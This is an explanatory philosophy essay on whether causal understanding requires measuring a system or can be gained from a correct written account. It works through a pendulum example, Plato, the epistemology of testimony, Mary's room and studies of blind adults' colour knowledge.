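# Does understanding a causal relation require measuring the system, or is a correct written account enough?

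## What is the difference between measuring a system and reading about it?

Causal understanding is a grasp of what makes something happen and what would happen if things were different. People gain it either by observing or changing a system themselves or by learning from someone else's account. Most of it comes from accounts, and few people who can explain the tides have ever measured one. Philosophers disagree about whether a correct account can provide everything that direct contact with a system does, and statisticians, psychologists and sociologists of science have joined the debate. The question also matters in practice because language models learn mostly from written text.

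Ana and Ben study pendulums in different ways. Ana cuts cords to different lengths, hangs different weights on them, sets them swinging and times them. Ben reads in a physics book that a pendulum's period, the time it takes to swing out and back once, depends on its length and not on its weight. For small swings, the book gives the formula T = 2π√(L/g), where T is the period in seconds, L is the length in metres and g is the strength of gravity, about 9.81 metres per second squared at the Earth's surface.

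For a cord of 1 metre, Ben divides 1 by 9.81, takes the square root and multiplies by 2π, which gives 2.01 seconds. The period depends on the square root of the length, so a cord a quarter as long, 0.25 metres, has half the period, about 1 second. Ana times the swings carefully and gets the same two numbers. For small swings, the only difference between Ana and Ben is that Ben finished sooner.

Then Ana pulls the weight out to 60 degrees and lets go. *Systematic approximations for the period of a finite amplitude pendulum* (Gatland, 2007) tabulates how far the exact period exceeds the small-swing value: by 1.7% at 30 degrees, 7.3% at 60 and 18% at 90. Ana's metre-long pendulum therefore takes 2.15 seconds, but Ben still expects 2.01. Smaller errors add up over many swings. According to a calculation in *Finding the period of a simple pendulum* (2018), a pendulum that starts at 45 degrees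 is half a period out of step with the formula after about 13 swings, so the weight's predicted position is at one end of its arc when the real weight is near the other.

Ana might not notice the difference on a single swing. The excess at 60 degrees is 0.15 seconds, and Lima and Arun, in *An accurate formula for the period of a simple pendulum*, put the average human reaction time at about 0.2 seconds. She could time ten swings and divide by ten, which works well when the swings are small. When they are large, air friction shrinks the arc from swing to swing, and the period shrinks with it. Lima and Arun avoided this problem by timing single half-swings with a laser and a light sensor. They also found that nylon cord stretches too much under a heavy weight, an effect the formula leaves out, so they used sewing thread instead.

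A better book would give Ben the correction Bernoulli found in 1749, which multiplies the small-swing period by 1 + θ₀²/16, where θ₀ is the starting angle in radians. For a starting angle of 60 degrees, or 1.047 radians, the factor is 1.069, so Ben would predict a period of 2.14 seconds. That is within half a percent of the true value, and probably closer than Ana would get with a single stopwatch measurement.

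Ben can work out that a metre-long pendulum would have a period of 4.9 seconds on the Moon by replacing 9.81 with 1.62 in the formula. Ana has never varied gravity, so she has no basis for an answer. But she can find out whether the clock in the hall runs slow, and Ben cannot. Ben might also apply the formula for a simple pendulum to a uniform metre-long bar swung from one end and get 2.01 seconds. The bar's period is 1.64 seconds, the same as that of a simple pendulum two-thirds as long. Ana would discover this in a minute, while Ben would have to read a chapter on solid bars. More reading can teach Ben about pendulums in general, but he won't know whether the hall clock runs slow until somebody measures it and tells him.

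### Five ways of learning about a pendulum

"Measuring" and "reading" are loose words, and between them they cover at least five situations.

| Situation | What the learner has | Medium | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being told the law | The formula, and the statement that weight makes no difference | Text | A conclusion |
| Being told the law and its reason | The same, with an explanation of why weight drops out | Text | A conclusion and what supports it |
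| Receiving reported data | A notebook of lengths, weights and times | Text | Observations or interventions, depending on how the times arose |
| Watching passively | A room of pendulums that somebody else hung, and a clock | Contact | Observations |
| Setting the lengths oneself | Cords, scissors, weights and a clock | Contact | Interventions |

The top two rows are descriptions, which state in words or formulas how a system behaves, with or without the reason. A description can be true and still of little use. *Is a Description Worth a Thousand Demonstrations?* (Nguyen, Jiang and Kong, 2026) studies the instructions people give to language models, and separates how much a description narrows the possibilities from how likely it is to concern the right task. Ben's book could fail in either way. "Long pendulums swing slowly" is true but vague, while the formula is precise but describes something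 other than the solid bar.

Ben can work out more if he also knows the reason for the formula. Lima and Arun derive the period from the conservation of energy. The energy the weight has at release, mgL(1 − cos θ₀), equals its energy of motion at any later angle θ, ½mL²(dθ/dt)², plus the height energy it still has there, mgL(1 − cos θ). The mass m multiplies every term, so it divides out, and the period cannot depend on it. Gravity pulls harder on a heavier weight, but the weight is harder to move in the same proportion. The reason also covers large swings. The pull back towards the middle grows with the sine of the angle, and the simple formula replaces the sine with the angle itself. At 60 degrees the angle is 1.05 radians and its sine is only 0.87, so the real pull is weaker than the formula assumes and the swing takes longer. Ben can therefore work out that his formula gives too short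 a period for large swings, even if his book never mentions it.

Reported data are someone else's measurements, passed on in writing. Philosophers have no agreed definition of measurement. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science*, most take it to involve interacting with a concrete system in order to represent aspects of it in abstract terms such as numbers, but that wording also fits some kinds of perceiving and talking that nobody would call measuring. Here, measuring more narrowly means taking a reading that the system itself produces, through an instrument or the senses, whether or not the measurer changes anything. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Measurement in Science* quotes the physicist Lord Kelvin's remark that without measurement one's knowledge is "of a meagre and unsatisfactory kind". Kelvin was talking about whether one can put a subject into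 numbers, and Ben has plenty of numbers, so the remark doesn't favor Ana, though people often cite it on her side.

Watching and intervening both count as measurement, but they can lead to different beliefs. Suppose a clockmaker's shop has large clocks with long pendulums and heavy weights, and small clocks with short pendulums and light ones. Someone who times them all will find that the heavy pendulums swing more slowly, but this doesn't show what would happen if the clockmaker hung a heavier weight on the same rod. The standard example in the philosophical literature is the barometer. Its reading falls before a storm because low pressure causes both, so pushing the needle down by hand would not bring rain.

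An intervention sets a variable from outside, so that any change in the outcome happens only through that variable. Writers on causation denote this by do(X = x), to distinguish setting X to x from observing that X equals x. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* explains that an intervention need not involve a person. If a knot slipped and lengthened Ana's cord by ten centimetres while changing nothing else that affects the period, the slip would be as much an intervention as a cut with her scissors. Whether understanding a cause requires interventions, and what can be worked out without them, are questions for the formal theory.

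Medium and content are therefore separate questions. If Ben reads the notebook in which Ana recorded what happened each time she changed a length or swapped a weight, he gets interventional data through text. The visitor to the clock shop sees real pendulums but gets only observational data. If the visitor comes away with the wrong idea about weight and Ben does not, contact with the pendulums did not prevent the mistake. Medium and content are not fully independent, because a bare conclusion can only come in words or symbols, and Ana has to infer hers from the pendulums. The original comparison changed both together. Ana had contact and interventions while Ben had text and a conclusion, so any difference between them could be due to either.

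### Understanding why and knowing why

Ben is supposed to lack an understanding of why, which differs from knowing why. Knowing why something happened is having the true and well-founded belief that it happened because of something else. Lawler (2018), replying to the philosopher Duncan Pritchard in *Understanding why, knowing why, and cognitive achievements*, treats this as ordinary factual knowledge, which a person can get by testimony, meaning from what someone else says or writes. On Lawler's account, understanding why also requires information about the facts or principles that connect the cause to the effect, the kind that answers the question "What does that have to do with it?" Ben can say what length has to do with the period if he has the energy argument, but not if he has only the bare law.

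Other philosophers define understanding by what a person can do. Morita (2024), in *Irreducibility of Understanding-Why to Knowledge of Cause*, sets out six abilities that Alison Hills proposed. Someone who understands why something is so can follow another person's explanation of it, explain it in her own words, infer the effect from the cause and the cause from the effect, and make both inferences in similar but not identical cases. Morita's example is Alice, who learns from a reliable chemistry textbook that the ammonia molecule is polar (its electric charge is unevenly spread) because of its pyramid shape. Alice knows why ammonia is polar, but she does not understand why if she cannot also infer from the water molecule's bent shape that water is polar.

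Together, these accounts give a workable definition. Understanding why something happens means grasping the reason well enough to explain it, apply it to new cases and say what would have happened otherwise.

Philosophers disagree about how much someone must know about a cause to understand why something happened. Bradford Skow holds that someone can know that litmus paper turned red because it was dipped in acid and still not understand why, because they don't know how acid does that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) records that others find this too strict. A cook who knows her eyes are watering because she is chopping onions surely understands why, even if she knows no chemistry. A third view is that the cook has some understanding, but not much. That seems right, and it means that Ana and Ben can each understand the pendulum to some degree. Ana can say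 what a longer cord would do, but if she has never wondered why weight makes no difference, Ben understands that point better because of his energy argument.

Philosophers revived this way of talking fairly recently. Scholars of ancient philosophy have argued since about 1980 that *episteme*, Plato and Aristotle's word for the highest kind of knowing, usually translated as "knowledge", is closer to "understanding", because it involved seeing how things fit together and what causes them. Later philosophers concentrated on how anyone could be sure of single facts, such as that I am sitting in front of a fire. In the twentieth century Carl Hempel, whose work shaped the theory of scientific explanation, distrusted understanding because he saw it as a feeling of satisfaction that a bad explanation could produce as easily as a good one.

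Around the end of the twentieth century, Catherine Elgin, Linda Zagzebski and Jonathan Kvanvig each argued that the theory of knowledge had neglected the value of understanding. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding in Epistemology* gives the example of a student who memorises many facts from a textbook and so knows a lot but understands very little. Henk de Regt then responded to Hempel's worry by distinguishing the feeling of understanding from actual understanding and arguing that a person can have either without the other.

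De Regt's distinction applies to Ana as much as to Ben. Handling a thing can make it feel familiar, but psychologists have found that people often believe they understand how pedals drive a bicycle forward when their explanations are badly wrong. Many of those people presumably ride bicycles.

### Three claims about contact

People who say that Ben is missing something may mean any of three things.

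Those who say understanding requires contact with a system may mean that contact is part of what understanding it is. On this view, Ben could have a book so complete that he answers every question Ana can, with equally good grounds, and still fall short of understanding the system. Anyone who holds this view has to explain what Ben lacks, since no test of prediction or explanation would reveal it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, drawing on work by Lipton and by Kuorikoski and Ylikoski, describes the idea that a person might grasp a causal structure directly by manipulating it, and only afterwards form a mental picture of it. That makes handling one route to understanding, but the view requires it to be the only route. The definition of understanding why leaves contact out, but this alone doesn't refute the view, because it may turn out that nobody can have the abilities the definition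 lists without some contact, if only enough to know what a swing or a second is.

A more modest claim is that measuring a system gives better evidence than reading about it. Ana saw the weights swing, whereas Ben has to trust that the book is right and has no misprint in the formula. This is often true, but it depends on the book and on Ana. Lima and Arun published what they measured with their laser and lead weight, and their readers have better evidence about large swings than Ana can get with her stopwatch. If measuring matters only as evidence, a good enough written account can give Ben grounds as good as Ana's.

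The weakest claim is that measuring a system is a convenient way to understand it. Ana notices without effort things that Ben must work out, such as which way his formula errs, and she finds out immediately when she guesses wrong. This would be a good reason to put pendulums in classrooms, but not to think that Ben must end up understanding less if he is patient.

A text-trained model is a language model that learned only by predicting the next word or word fragment in written text. Its training text may include both Ben's book and Ana's notebook, but the model has had no contact with a pendulum. It could still, in principle, fully understand why long pendulums swing slowly if contact is only evidence or a convenience, but not if contact is part of understanding itself.

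## Can understanding be passed on in words?

Plato made an early version of the complaint against Ben. In the *Theaetetus*, which probably dates from about 369 BC according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Plato on Knowledge in the Theaetetus*, the young mathematician Theaetetus suggests that knowledge is simply true belief. Socrates replies with the example of a jury hearing a case about a robbery that none of the jurors saw. Skilled speakers persuade them of the right verdict in the short time that the court's clock allows. The jurors now have a true belief about the robbery, but Socrates denies that they know what happened, because only someone who saw a robbery can know about it.

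In the *Meno*, Socrates makes a similar comparison between a man who has travelled the road to Larissa, a town in northern Greece, and one who has only a correct opinion about which way it runs. The second man would guide a party there just as well, but Socrates counts only the traveller as knowing the way. Ben is much like the second man, since his predictions for small swings were as good as Ana's.

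Wolfsdorf (2013), in *Plato's Epistemology*, reads both dialogues as treating knowledge as true belief with some further component. Socrates seems to give two answers about what that component is. In 1980 the classical scholar Myles Burnyeat pointed out that they conflict, in an argument that Nawar (2013) reconstructs in *Knowledge and True Belief at Theaetetus 201a–c*. Socrates says the jurors lack knowledge because the speakers have time to persuade them but not to teach them, which implies that with more time they could have come to know. But he also says they lack it because they were not at the scene, which more time could not change. Burnyeat concluded that Plato cared more about understanding than about what justifies a belief. On his reading, knowing something in Plato's sense requires having a suitable explanation of it. This fits the *Meno*, where reasoning about the cause turns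 true belief into knowledge.

Nawar thinks this is right about the philosopher's kind of knowledge but wrong about the eyewitness. Someone who sees a robbery may not know why it happened, and someone who walks to Larissa doesn't learn why the road runs where it does, yet Plato uses both as examples of people who know. The conflict disappears if Socrates means only that some things can be known just by seeing them, while others can be learned from a teacher. The eyewitness and the pupil then each reach the truth by using a capacity of their own. The jurors don't, because they sat in their hundreds listening to long speeches and could not question the speakers. Plato elsewhere compares speech-writers to snake charmers. In the *Meno*, by contrast, Socrates leads a slave through a geometry problem by asking him questions, and insists that the slave found the answers for himself.

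So there are two complaints about hearsay here, that the jurors have not thought the matter through and that they did not witness it. A juror could think it through by spending a week with the evidence, but he could not become a witness. Plato himself may not have separated the two complaints. According to Burnyeat, in *Episteme*, scholars debated from the 1950s to the early 1970s whether Plato ever clearly distinguished knowing that something is so, knowing how to do something, and knowing a thing by acquaintance, which means having met or perceived it.

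### The case against being told

Many recent philosophers have doubted that one person can give understanding to another in words, and *Testifying Understanding* (Boyd 2017) collects their main statements. Linda Zagzebski holds that testimony can give people knowledge but not understanding. A good teacher can at best recreate the conditions that produce understanding, because learners have to work it out in their own minds. Alison Hills agrees that understanding why does not depend on testimony as knowing why does.

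Duncan Pritchard gives the standard example. A father understands that his house burned down because of faulty wiring. His young son asks why, and the father tells him. The boy now has the right answer, but he has no idea how faulty wiring could start a fire, so he doesn't understand why the house burned down.

Hazlett, in *Understanding and Testimony*, is less sure that this separates knowing from understanding. The boy might just as naturally say that he doesn't really know why the house burned down. Or he might say that he understands why (it was the wiring) but can't see how the fire started. This is a fair criticism of the vocabulary, but the boy is still missing something, whatever we call it.

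Hills's list of six abilities gives the most exact account of what Ben is missing. Let p be a fact and q the reason for it, and let p\* and q\* be a similar fact and its reason. For Ben, p can be the fact that a heavy weight and a light one take the same time to swing on cords of equal length. Then q, the reason behind the energy argument, is that the pull on a weight and the difficulty of moving it grow in the same proportion.

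| What the person can do | What Ben would have to do |
|---|---|
| Follow someone else's explanation of why p | Follow the energy argument in his book |
| Explain in their own words why p | Tell a friend about the pull and the difficulty of moving, without reciting the book |
| Conclude from q that p is true, or probably true | Work out from the two proportions that the weights must keep time with each other |
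| Conclude from q\* that p\* is true, or probably true | Conclude that a heavy weight on a spring bobs more slowly than a light one, on learning that the spring pulls both equally hard for the same stretch |
| Given p, give the right explanation, q | Name the two proportions when someone asks why the weights keep time |
| Given p\*, give the right explanation, q\* | Explain why a hammer and a feather, dropped together on the airless Moon, land together |

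If Ben has read only the formula and a note that weight makes no difference, he has none of the six abilities. If he has read the energy argument, he can do the first thing on the list immediately and the rest with some thought. Ana has hung both weights and watched them swing at the same rate, but this alone gives her none of the abilities. Nothing on the list requires either of them to have encountered a pendulum.

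Pritchard's boy is like Ben with the bare formula. He was told the cause in one sentence, but not how it produced the effect. Seeing the burnt wires would probably not help him much.

### Is understanding an achievement?

Hazlett sets out the pessimists' reasons as short arguments. The one he draws from Pritchard runs as follows.

1. Understanding is an intellectual achievement.
2. Nothing that a person gets by testimony is an intellectual achievement.
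3. Therefore nobody gets understanding by testimony.

Pritchard defines an achievement as a success that comes from ability and either overcomes a significant obstacle or uses a significant level of ability. He contrasts this with the case of Jenny, who asks a passer-by in Chicago the way to the Sears Tower. She comes to know where the tower is, but her success is mostly due to the passer-by.

Both premises have counterexamples. If you come home to find your pillow in shreds and your dog chewing a piece of it, you understand immediately why the pillow is ruined, without overcoming any obstacle. Against the second premise, Hazlett points out that learning from words can be hard work. The hearer needs the right concepts, and has to work out what the speaker means and judge whether the speaker is reliable and sincere.

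Pritchard could reply that the pillow example is too easy to count as understanding. Boyd argues that even if it is, an easy success can still be an achievement. Tiger Woods sinks long putts with ease, and Pritchard still counts them as achievements because of the ability behind them. The same applies to an expert who understands a new result as soon as a colleague explains it. If ease cancelled the achievement, people would gain less new understanding of their own field as they became better at it, which can't be right.

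Even if the argument succeeded, it would show only that understanding takes effort, and Ben can make an effort in an armchair.

### Is understanding an ability?

Hills's list suggests a different argument.

1. Understanding consists at least partly of abilities.
2. Nobody can pass on an ability by testimony.
3. Therefore nobody can pass on understanding by testimony.

Hazlett disputes the first premise. Someone who understands why the climate is changing can explain it, predict what a policy would do, and say what would have happened if people had burned something other than fossil fuels. They can do these things *because* they understand, so the abilities are consequences of understanding, not parts of it. Understanding could require an ability and still be passed on by testimony. Knowing a fact requires being able to draw its obvious consequences, and people don't get that ability from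 testimony, but they still learn facts from each other.

One objection is that students often come to understand something by trying to explain it, so the ability to explain seems to come before the understanding. Hazlett compares this to groping for the light switch in a dark hotel room. By finding it once, you learn where it is, and this knowledge gives you the lasting ability to find it again.

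Morita takes the opposite view and identifies understanding why with acquiring the abilities. It is hard to see what would settle whether understanding or the abilities come first, because we may never find one without the other in practice. A person who understood climate change but could neither explain it nor answer any question about it would be a very strange case. The argument is weak even if understanding does consist of abilities, because the speaker doesn't need to supply all of them. The hearer may already have most of them, or may build them while thinking about what he has heard.

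The second premise is also doubtful. Hills holds that the abilities involved in understanding come from practice. Hazlett's counterexample is the chef Jacques Pépin's method for testing meat. With the thumb touching the index finger, the muscle below the thumb feels as firm as rare meat when pressed. Adding the middle finger makes it feel like medium rare, the ring finger like medium, and the little finger like well done. A cook who reads this can test a steak correctly the first time.

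The example works only because the instructions refer the cook to the feel of his own hand. Someone who had never pressed anything would learn nothing from them, and some laboratory skills may be even harder to teach in writing. The abilities on Hills's list are easier to learn from a page because they consist of drawing conclusions and giving reasons, which Ben can practise on the problems at the end of the chapter.

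### Is understanding a kind of acquaintance?

The remaining argument is the only one that is directly about contact with the system.

1. Understanding is a kind of acquaintance.
2. Nobody can pass on acquaintance by testimony.
3. Therefore nobody can pass on understanding by testimony.

The second premise is clearly true. Acquaintance depends on a person's history, so nobody is acquainted with the streets of Kinshasa without having been there, however good the guidebook. If the first premise were also true, no book could be good enough for Ben. Zagzebski comes close to stating the first premise when she describes understanding as direct awareness of the thing understood.

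But the first premise is implausible for understanding why. As Hazlett points out, we understand why historical events happened and how processes too small to see work, though we aren't acquainted with them. Parents can understand why there are no ice cream bars left without having seen their children take them. It isn't clear what acquaintance with natural selection or the Industrial Revolution would be. Acquaintance isn't enough for understanding either, since the eyewitness in Nawar's example sees the whole robbery and may still not understand why it happened.

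Zagzebski could mean only that a person who understands is directly aware of how the parts of an explanation fit together. This weaker claim is more plausible, but it no longer supports the argument, because Ben became aware of how the parts of the energy argument fit together by reading.

Someone could also give up the first premise and claim only that understanding must rest on acquaintance. Hazlett replies that we often understand why something happened by inferring the best explanation from other evidence. Sometimes we do need to see for ourselves. In the film *The Matrix*, Morpheus is right to tell Neo that nobody can be told what the Matrix is, because nobody would reasonably believe it on another person's word. But this is a problem about evidence, and it affects knowledge of facts as much as understanding.

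Hazlett treats basketball's triangle offense as a similar case. It is a system of passing and movement that may be impossible to understand without seeing it in action. The case seems slightly different, though, because a fan could believe every word the coach said and still fail to picture how the players move.

 Watching a game would help him form the picture, though a good animation might do it as well.

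Somebody has to have measured the system, but it doesn't have to be the person who understands it. On Hazlett's account, a person who relies on testimony trusts the speaker to be credible, may refer doubters back to the speaker, and may blame the speaker if the claim turns out to be false. The speaker may have relied on somebody else, but we expect the chain to end with a person who has evidence of their own. If a friend doubts what Ben tells her about large swings, he can send her to his book, and the book's author can send her to Lima and Arun, who timed the swings with a laser.

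Ben also needs to know what the words in his book mean. Whether people can fully understand words for things they have never perceived, as when a blind person talks about colour, is a separate question.

### Explaining is more than asserting

Zagzebski has another reason to doubt that testimony can pass on understanding. She thinks understanding involves seeing how parts relate to each other and to a whole, and that a person may hold these relations in mind as a map, a graph or a model. She assumes that testimony passes on one claim at a time.

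Hazlett calls this an overly simple model of testimony, in which one person asserts something and the other believes it. People who explain things also make comparisons and answer questions. Alfred Hitchcock explained suspense by comparing a bomb under a table that explodes, which is surprise, with one that doesn't, which is suspense. A father who is asked whether his daughter is an introvert might reply that she steals the show at dinner parties but finds them exhausting. The listener then understands the daughter better than if he had answered yes or no.

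Pritchard's father could have done the same by telling his son that electricity heats a wire, as it does in a toaster, and that a damaged wire can get hot enough to set fire to the wood beside it. A boy who has seen a toaster would then understand quite a lot. He could probably work out that a wire running through brick would have been less dangerous. The example shows that the father said too little, not that words could not have given his son understanding.

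A pessimist might object that this is no longer testimony, and that is partly right. If Ben works through the energy argument, he doesn't have to take the author's word that weight makes no difference. He relies on the author only for the starting points, such as the conservation of energy. Hazlett accepts that being persuaded by another person's argument differs from taking their word. But Zagzebski never denied that a good teacher can help a student to understand. She and Hazlett disagree about whether the teacher passes the understanding on or only helps to produce it, and on either view Ben can end up with it.

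### What is easy depends on the listener

Boyd argues that a single plain statement is sometimes enough. Someone who is told that you play the video game Pong by moving the paddle to hit the square understands how to play. Boyd calls this "easy understanding", which requires no special background or skill. Other things are easy only for particular people. An experienced boxer who learns that fighting a left-hander is like fighting a right-hander, except that you have to counter the left, may understand immediately how to do it, while a beginner would have to spar first.

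The boxer can already see how the pieces connect, so he doesn't get that ability from his informant. The new information fits into connections he has already grasped. People also need background to learn plain facts from others, because they can't believe a sentence they can't interpret. Boyd concludes that understanding and knowledge do not differ in kind in this respect. Testimony may be unable to give a particular listener difficult understanding, but that is because it is difficult for that listener.

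If the father tells an electrician that faulty wiring burned the house down, the electrician understands why it burned, but the boy, who heard the same words, does not. Palmira, in *Defending Nonreductionism About Understanding*, discusses a similar example from the philosopher Paulina Sliwa. A doctor and a layperson both learn that a friend died of small cell lung cancer, but the doctor understands the death better.

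The background needed to understand a written account may all come ultimately from handling things, but it needn't come from the system in question. The boxer got his in the ring, though he needn't have fought a left-hander, and the boy needed contact with a toaster rather than a house fire. Boyd accepts that nobody masters an unfamiliar skill in one conversation, and Boyd's argument doesn't rule out that words only rearrange what contact has already supplied. At most, this shows that Ben must have had contact with something, such as a playground swing, and not that he must have timed a pendulum.

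### Does knowing the cause already bring understanding?

If understanding is a kind of knowledge, there is less reason to think that testimony can't provide it. Sliwa (2014), in *Understanding and Knowing*, argues that a person understands why something is so if and only if they know why it is so. Part of her evidence is that it sounds contradictory to say that Jane understands why a drug is effective but doesn't know why. Palmira replies that this shows only that speakers assume knowing and understanding are the same, and that they may be wrong.

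Simply equating understanding why with knowing why makes it hard to explain how one person can understand better than another. Suppose one person learns from a reliable informant that faulty wiring caused a fire, and an electrician works it out by inspecting the house. Both know why the house burned down, but the electrician understands it better. *Is Understanding Reducible?* presents the knowledge-based answer, which is that the electrician knows more about related matters, such as how wires become faulty and why houses burn. In her later work, Sliwa accordingly holds that understanding why requires *enough* knowledge why, with the amount depending on context. A person has more of this knowledge the more possibilities they can recognise and rule out. The doctor can rule out other kinds of lung cancer that the layperson has never heard of.

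Palmira objects that this leads to an infinite regress. To consider the possibilities that matter in a context, a person must know enough about the context. Knowing enough about that requires ruling out further possibilities, which depend on a further context, and so on. I don't think the regress has to start, 

because a doctor's training can lead her to consider the right possibilities without her holding any view about contexts.

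The historian of Rome is a harder case for Sliwa. If understanding is just knowledge, only new knowledge or better connections between pieces of knowledge can directly improve it. But a historian's understanding of why the Roman Empire collapsed draws on a wide range of beliefs and assumptions, and *Is Understanding Reducible?* plausibly argues that some of them must fall short of knowledge. This is a problem for the view that understanding is knowledge, but it doesn't support the view that understanding requires contact with the system, because the historian's assumptions come from inference and other people's books.

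Hu (2018), in *Is knowledge of causes sufficient for understanding?*, defends the more modest claim that anyone who knows what caused an event has at least a rudimentary understanding of why it happened. In Hu's example, a child pushes a toy car and believes that it's moving because she pushed it, but she has no idea what would have happened if she hadn't. Intuitively, she doesn't know that her push moved the car.

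1. A person knows a claim only if they can rule out the relevant alternatives to it.
2. So a person who knows that Y caused X can rule out certain other events as causes of X.
3. Someone who can rule out another event can say that X would still have happened if that event had been different.
4. So anyone who knows the cause can answer some what-if questions.

A child who knows that her push moved the car can say, for instance, that the car would still have moved if she had given her dog a different name.

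Morita's 2024 reply, in the journal *Disputatio*, accepts all four steps and denies that they show what Hu wants. The child could rule out the dog's name before she knew what moved the car. In the same way, Morita can be sure that a cat sitting on a keyboard did not cause a car crash near the station, without knowing what did. Answering such questions takes a grasp of what causes are in general, which a person needs before they can know any particular cause. Understanding why brings new abilities, which show up in harder questions. A student may know that ammonia is polar because its molecule is a pyramid, and still be unable to say what would follow if the atoms lay flat, with the nitrogen at the centre of an equilateral triangle. (The pulls of the three hydrogen atoms would then balance, and the molecule would not be polar.)

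Another of Morita's examples concerns typhoons, which turn anticlockwise in the northern hemisphere because of the Earth's rotation. Someone who has learned this may expect draining bathwater to do the same. An explanation that includes the formula for the sideways acceleration produced by the rotation shows why it needn't. The acceleration is 2Ωv sin φ, where Ω is the Earth's rate of rotation (0.000073 radians per second), v is the speed of the water and φ is the latitude. For water moving at 0.1 metres per second at 45 degrees north, this is about 0.00001 metres per second squared, or a millionth of the acceleration due to gravity. Any swirl left over from filling the bath will usually overwhelm it. The same small effect can build up in a typhoon because a typhoon is hundreds of kilometres wide and lasts for days.

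Morita is right that a bare causal claim leaves such questions open. But the student who gets the bathtub wrong needs a fuller explanation. Watching baths drain would be a poor substitute, since they swirl either way. Similarly, Ben could have avoided his mistake about the solid bar by noticing that in the energy argument, all the mass is at the end of the cord.

### Does it matter how one came by the account?

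Suppose Ben has all six abilities. Jonathan Kvanvig's best-known example bears on whether it still matters how he got them. A reader has learned from a book why the Comanche dominated the southern plains of North America from the late seventeenth to the late nineteenth century. He can answer questions about it correctly and sees how the pieces fit together, but what he read was accurate only by luck. Kvanvig holds that such luck would rule out knowledge but not understanding, because knowledge needs a reliable connection between the mind and the facts. Once the account is true, what matters for understanding is "internal to cognition", meaning that the person sees how the pieces of information explain and support each other.

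Sliwa discusses Hills's version of the same case. A school receives a set of very inaccurate history books, and by chance you get the only accurate one. You read that Stalin was responsible for millions of deaths and conclude that he was evil. Hills thinks you understand why he was evil but don't know why, because you could easily have had one of the other books.

According to Boyd, Pritchard takes a middle position. He thinks a person who gets the facts in the right way still understands, even if they could easily have gone wrong. For example, someone who asks a real fire officer why the house burned down understands why, even if they might easily have asked an impostor. But he thinks a person does not understand if their belief is true only by coincidence, for reasons unconnected with the facts.

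Sliwa replies that the luck in Hills's case doesn't rule out knowledge either, and she notes that Grimm (2006), in *Is Understanding a Species of Knowledge?*, reaches a similar conclusion. A detective who notices the decisive clue only because a spider walks over it is lucky to find the clue, but she then knows who the murderer is. Similarly, a surgeon who happens to pick the one accurate journal from a stack, and reads there how a new hepatitis drug works, knows how it works. This seems right, because people often come across good evidence by chance, and if that were enough to rule out knowledge, we would know much less than we think.

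The disagreement matters less for Ben than it might seem. If Kvanvig is right, the source of a true account doesn't matter once a person commands it, so getting it from a pendulum adds nothing. If Sliwa is right, the source has to be good enough to give knowledge, and an accurate book backed by evidence can be. Neither requires the reader to have met the Comanche of that period, which no living historian has done.

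However, Kvanvig requires the account to be true. A second book on the Comanche could be just as clear and well organised but give the wrong causes. Its reader could answer questions just as fluently and would feel that everything fitted together just as well. Only the reader of the true book would understand why the Comanche dominated the plains, but neither reader could tell from the fit alone which book they had. Somebody has to compare the books with the surviving records. Ben has the same problem with his physics book, but he can solve it more easily, by hanging a weight on a cord and timing it or by asking Ana what she found.

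## Can someone understand words for things they have never perceived?

Ben can check his physics book against a real pendulum because he knows what the book's words mean. He has lifted heavy things, seen cords hang from hooks and waited for seconds to pass. A reader who had never come across weight, length or time in any form might learn to recite the energy argument without knowing what it was about. Philosophers and computer scientists call the connection between a word or symbol and the thing it stands for *grounding*. If grounding a word requires perceiving the thing, some readers will not understand parts of a correct account, and no further writing can help them.

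Colour is the usual test case because people perceive it only with their eyes, whereas they can also feel length and weight.

### What Mary lacks and what she has

In 1982 the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a scientist, Mary, who has spent her whole life in a black-and-white room. She has learned every physical fact about colour and colour vision from black-and-white books and a black-and-white television. Then she walks out and sees a ripe tomato. Jackson thought it obvious that she learns what it is like to see red, and he concluded that physical science leaves some facts out. Philosophers have disputed that conclusion ever since, and Jackson later gave it up. But most agree that Mary gains something, if only an ability or a new way of thinking about a fact she already knew.

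Before she leaves the room, Mary can already explain why the tomato looks red. It contains lycopene, a pigment that absorbs blue and green light and reflects most of the red. The eye has three kinds of colour receptor. Red light excites one kind, the long-wave receptors, much more than the other two, and the brain compares their signals. Mary can work out that the tomato would look almost black under a lamp that gives only green light, and that someone without long-wave receptors would have trouble picking it out among the leaves. So she understands why tomatoes look red, whereas many people who have seen thousands of tomatoes could work out none of this.

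Not knowing what red looks like doesn't make Mary's explanation less complete than anyone else's. She can't say why red looks the way it does rather than the way green does, but neither can people who have seen both colours. They know from experience what each one looks like, but not why long-wave light should produce one and not the other.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2024), in *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, doubts that an ideally rational Mary could answer any new questions after leaving the room. Seeing colour might only help her answer the old ones faster. A Mary with ordinary human limits might do better outside, because she could now picture a colour instead of calculating. Her most obvious difficulty would be recognising colours. If someone showed her a red card and a green one, she would need a spectrometer, or an object whose colour she already knew, such as a tomato,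 to tell which was which.

### What people born blind know about colour

Mary is hypothetical, but people blind from birth have learned about colour from what others say and write. The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make them understand colour. He argued that a blind man might learn that marigolds are yellow and suppose that "yellow" meant how marigolds feel to the touch.

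*Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults* (Kim, Elli and Bedny, 2019), from Marina Bedny's group at Johns Hopkins University, compared 20 adults blind from birth with 20 sighted adults of similar age and education, and used a further 35 sighted people online as a reference. Participants read the names of 30 animals on cards, in Braille or in print, and sorted them into piles by shape, then by skin texture, then by colour. For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put both in the same pile, and correlated the blind group's counts with the sighted group's. They also measured how uniformly the sighted participants described their piles.

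| Sorted by | Correlation between blind and sighted groups (1 = same pattern) | Uniformity of sighted people's descriptions (1 = everyone used the same words) |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.81 | 0.11 |
| Skin texture | 0.77 | 0.17 |
| Colour | 0.35 | 0.47 |

The blind participants did worst on colour, even though sighted people describe it in the same few words. The sighted participants grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white, and pigs with flamingos as pink, but the blind participants formed no such groups. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions, because then they should have done best on colour.

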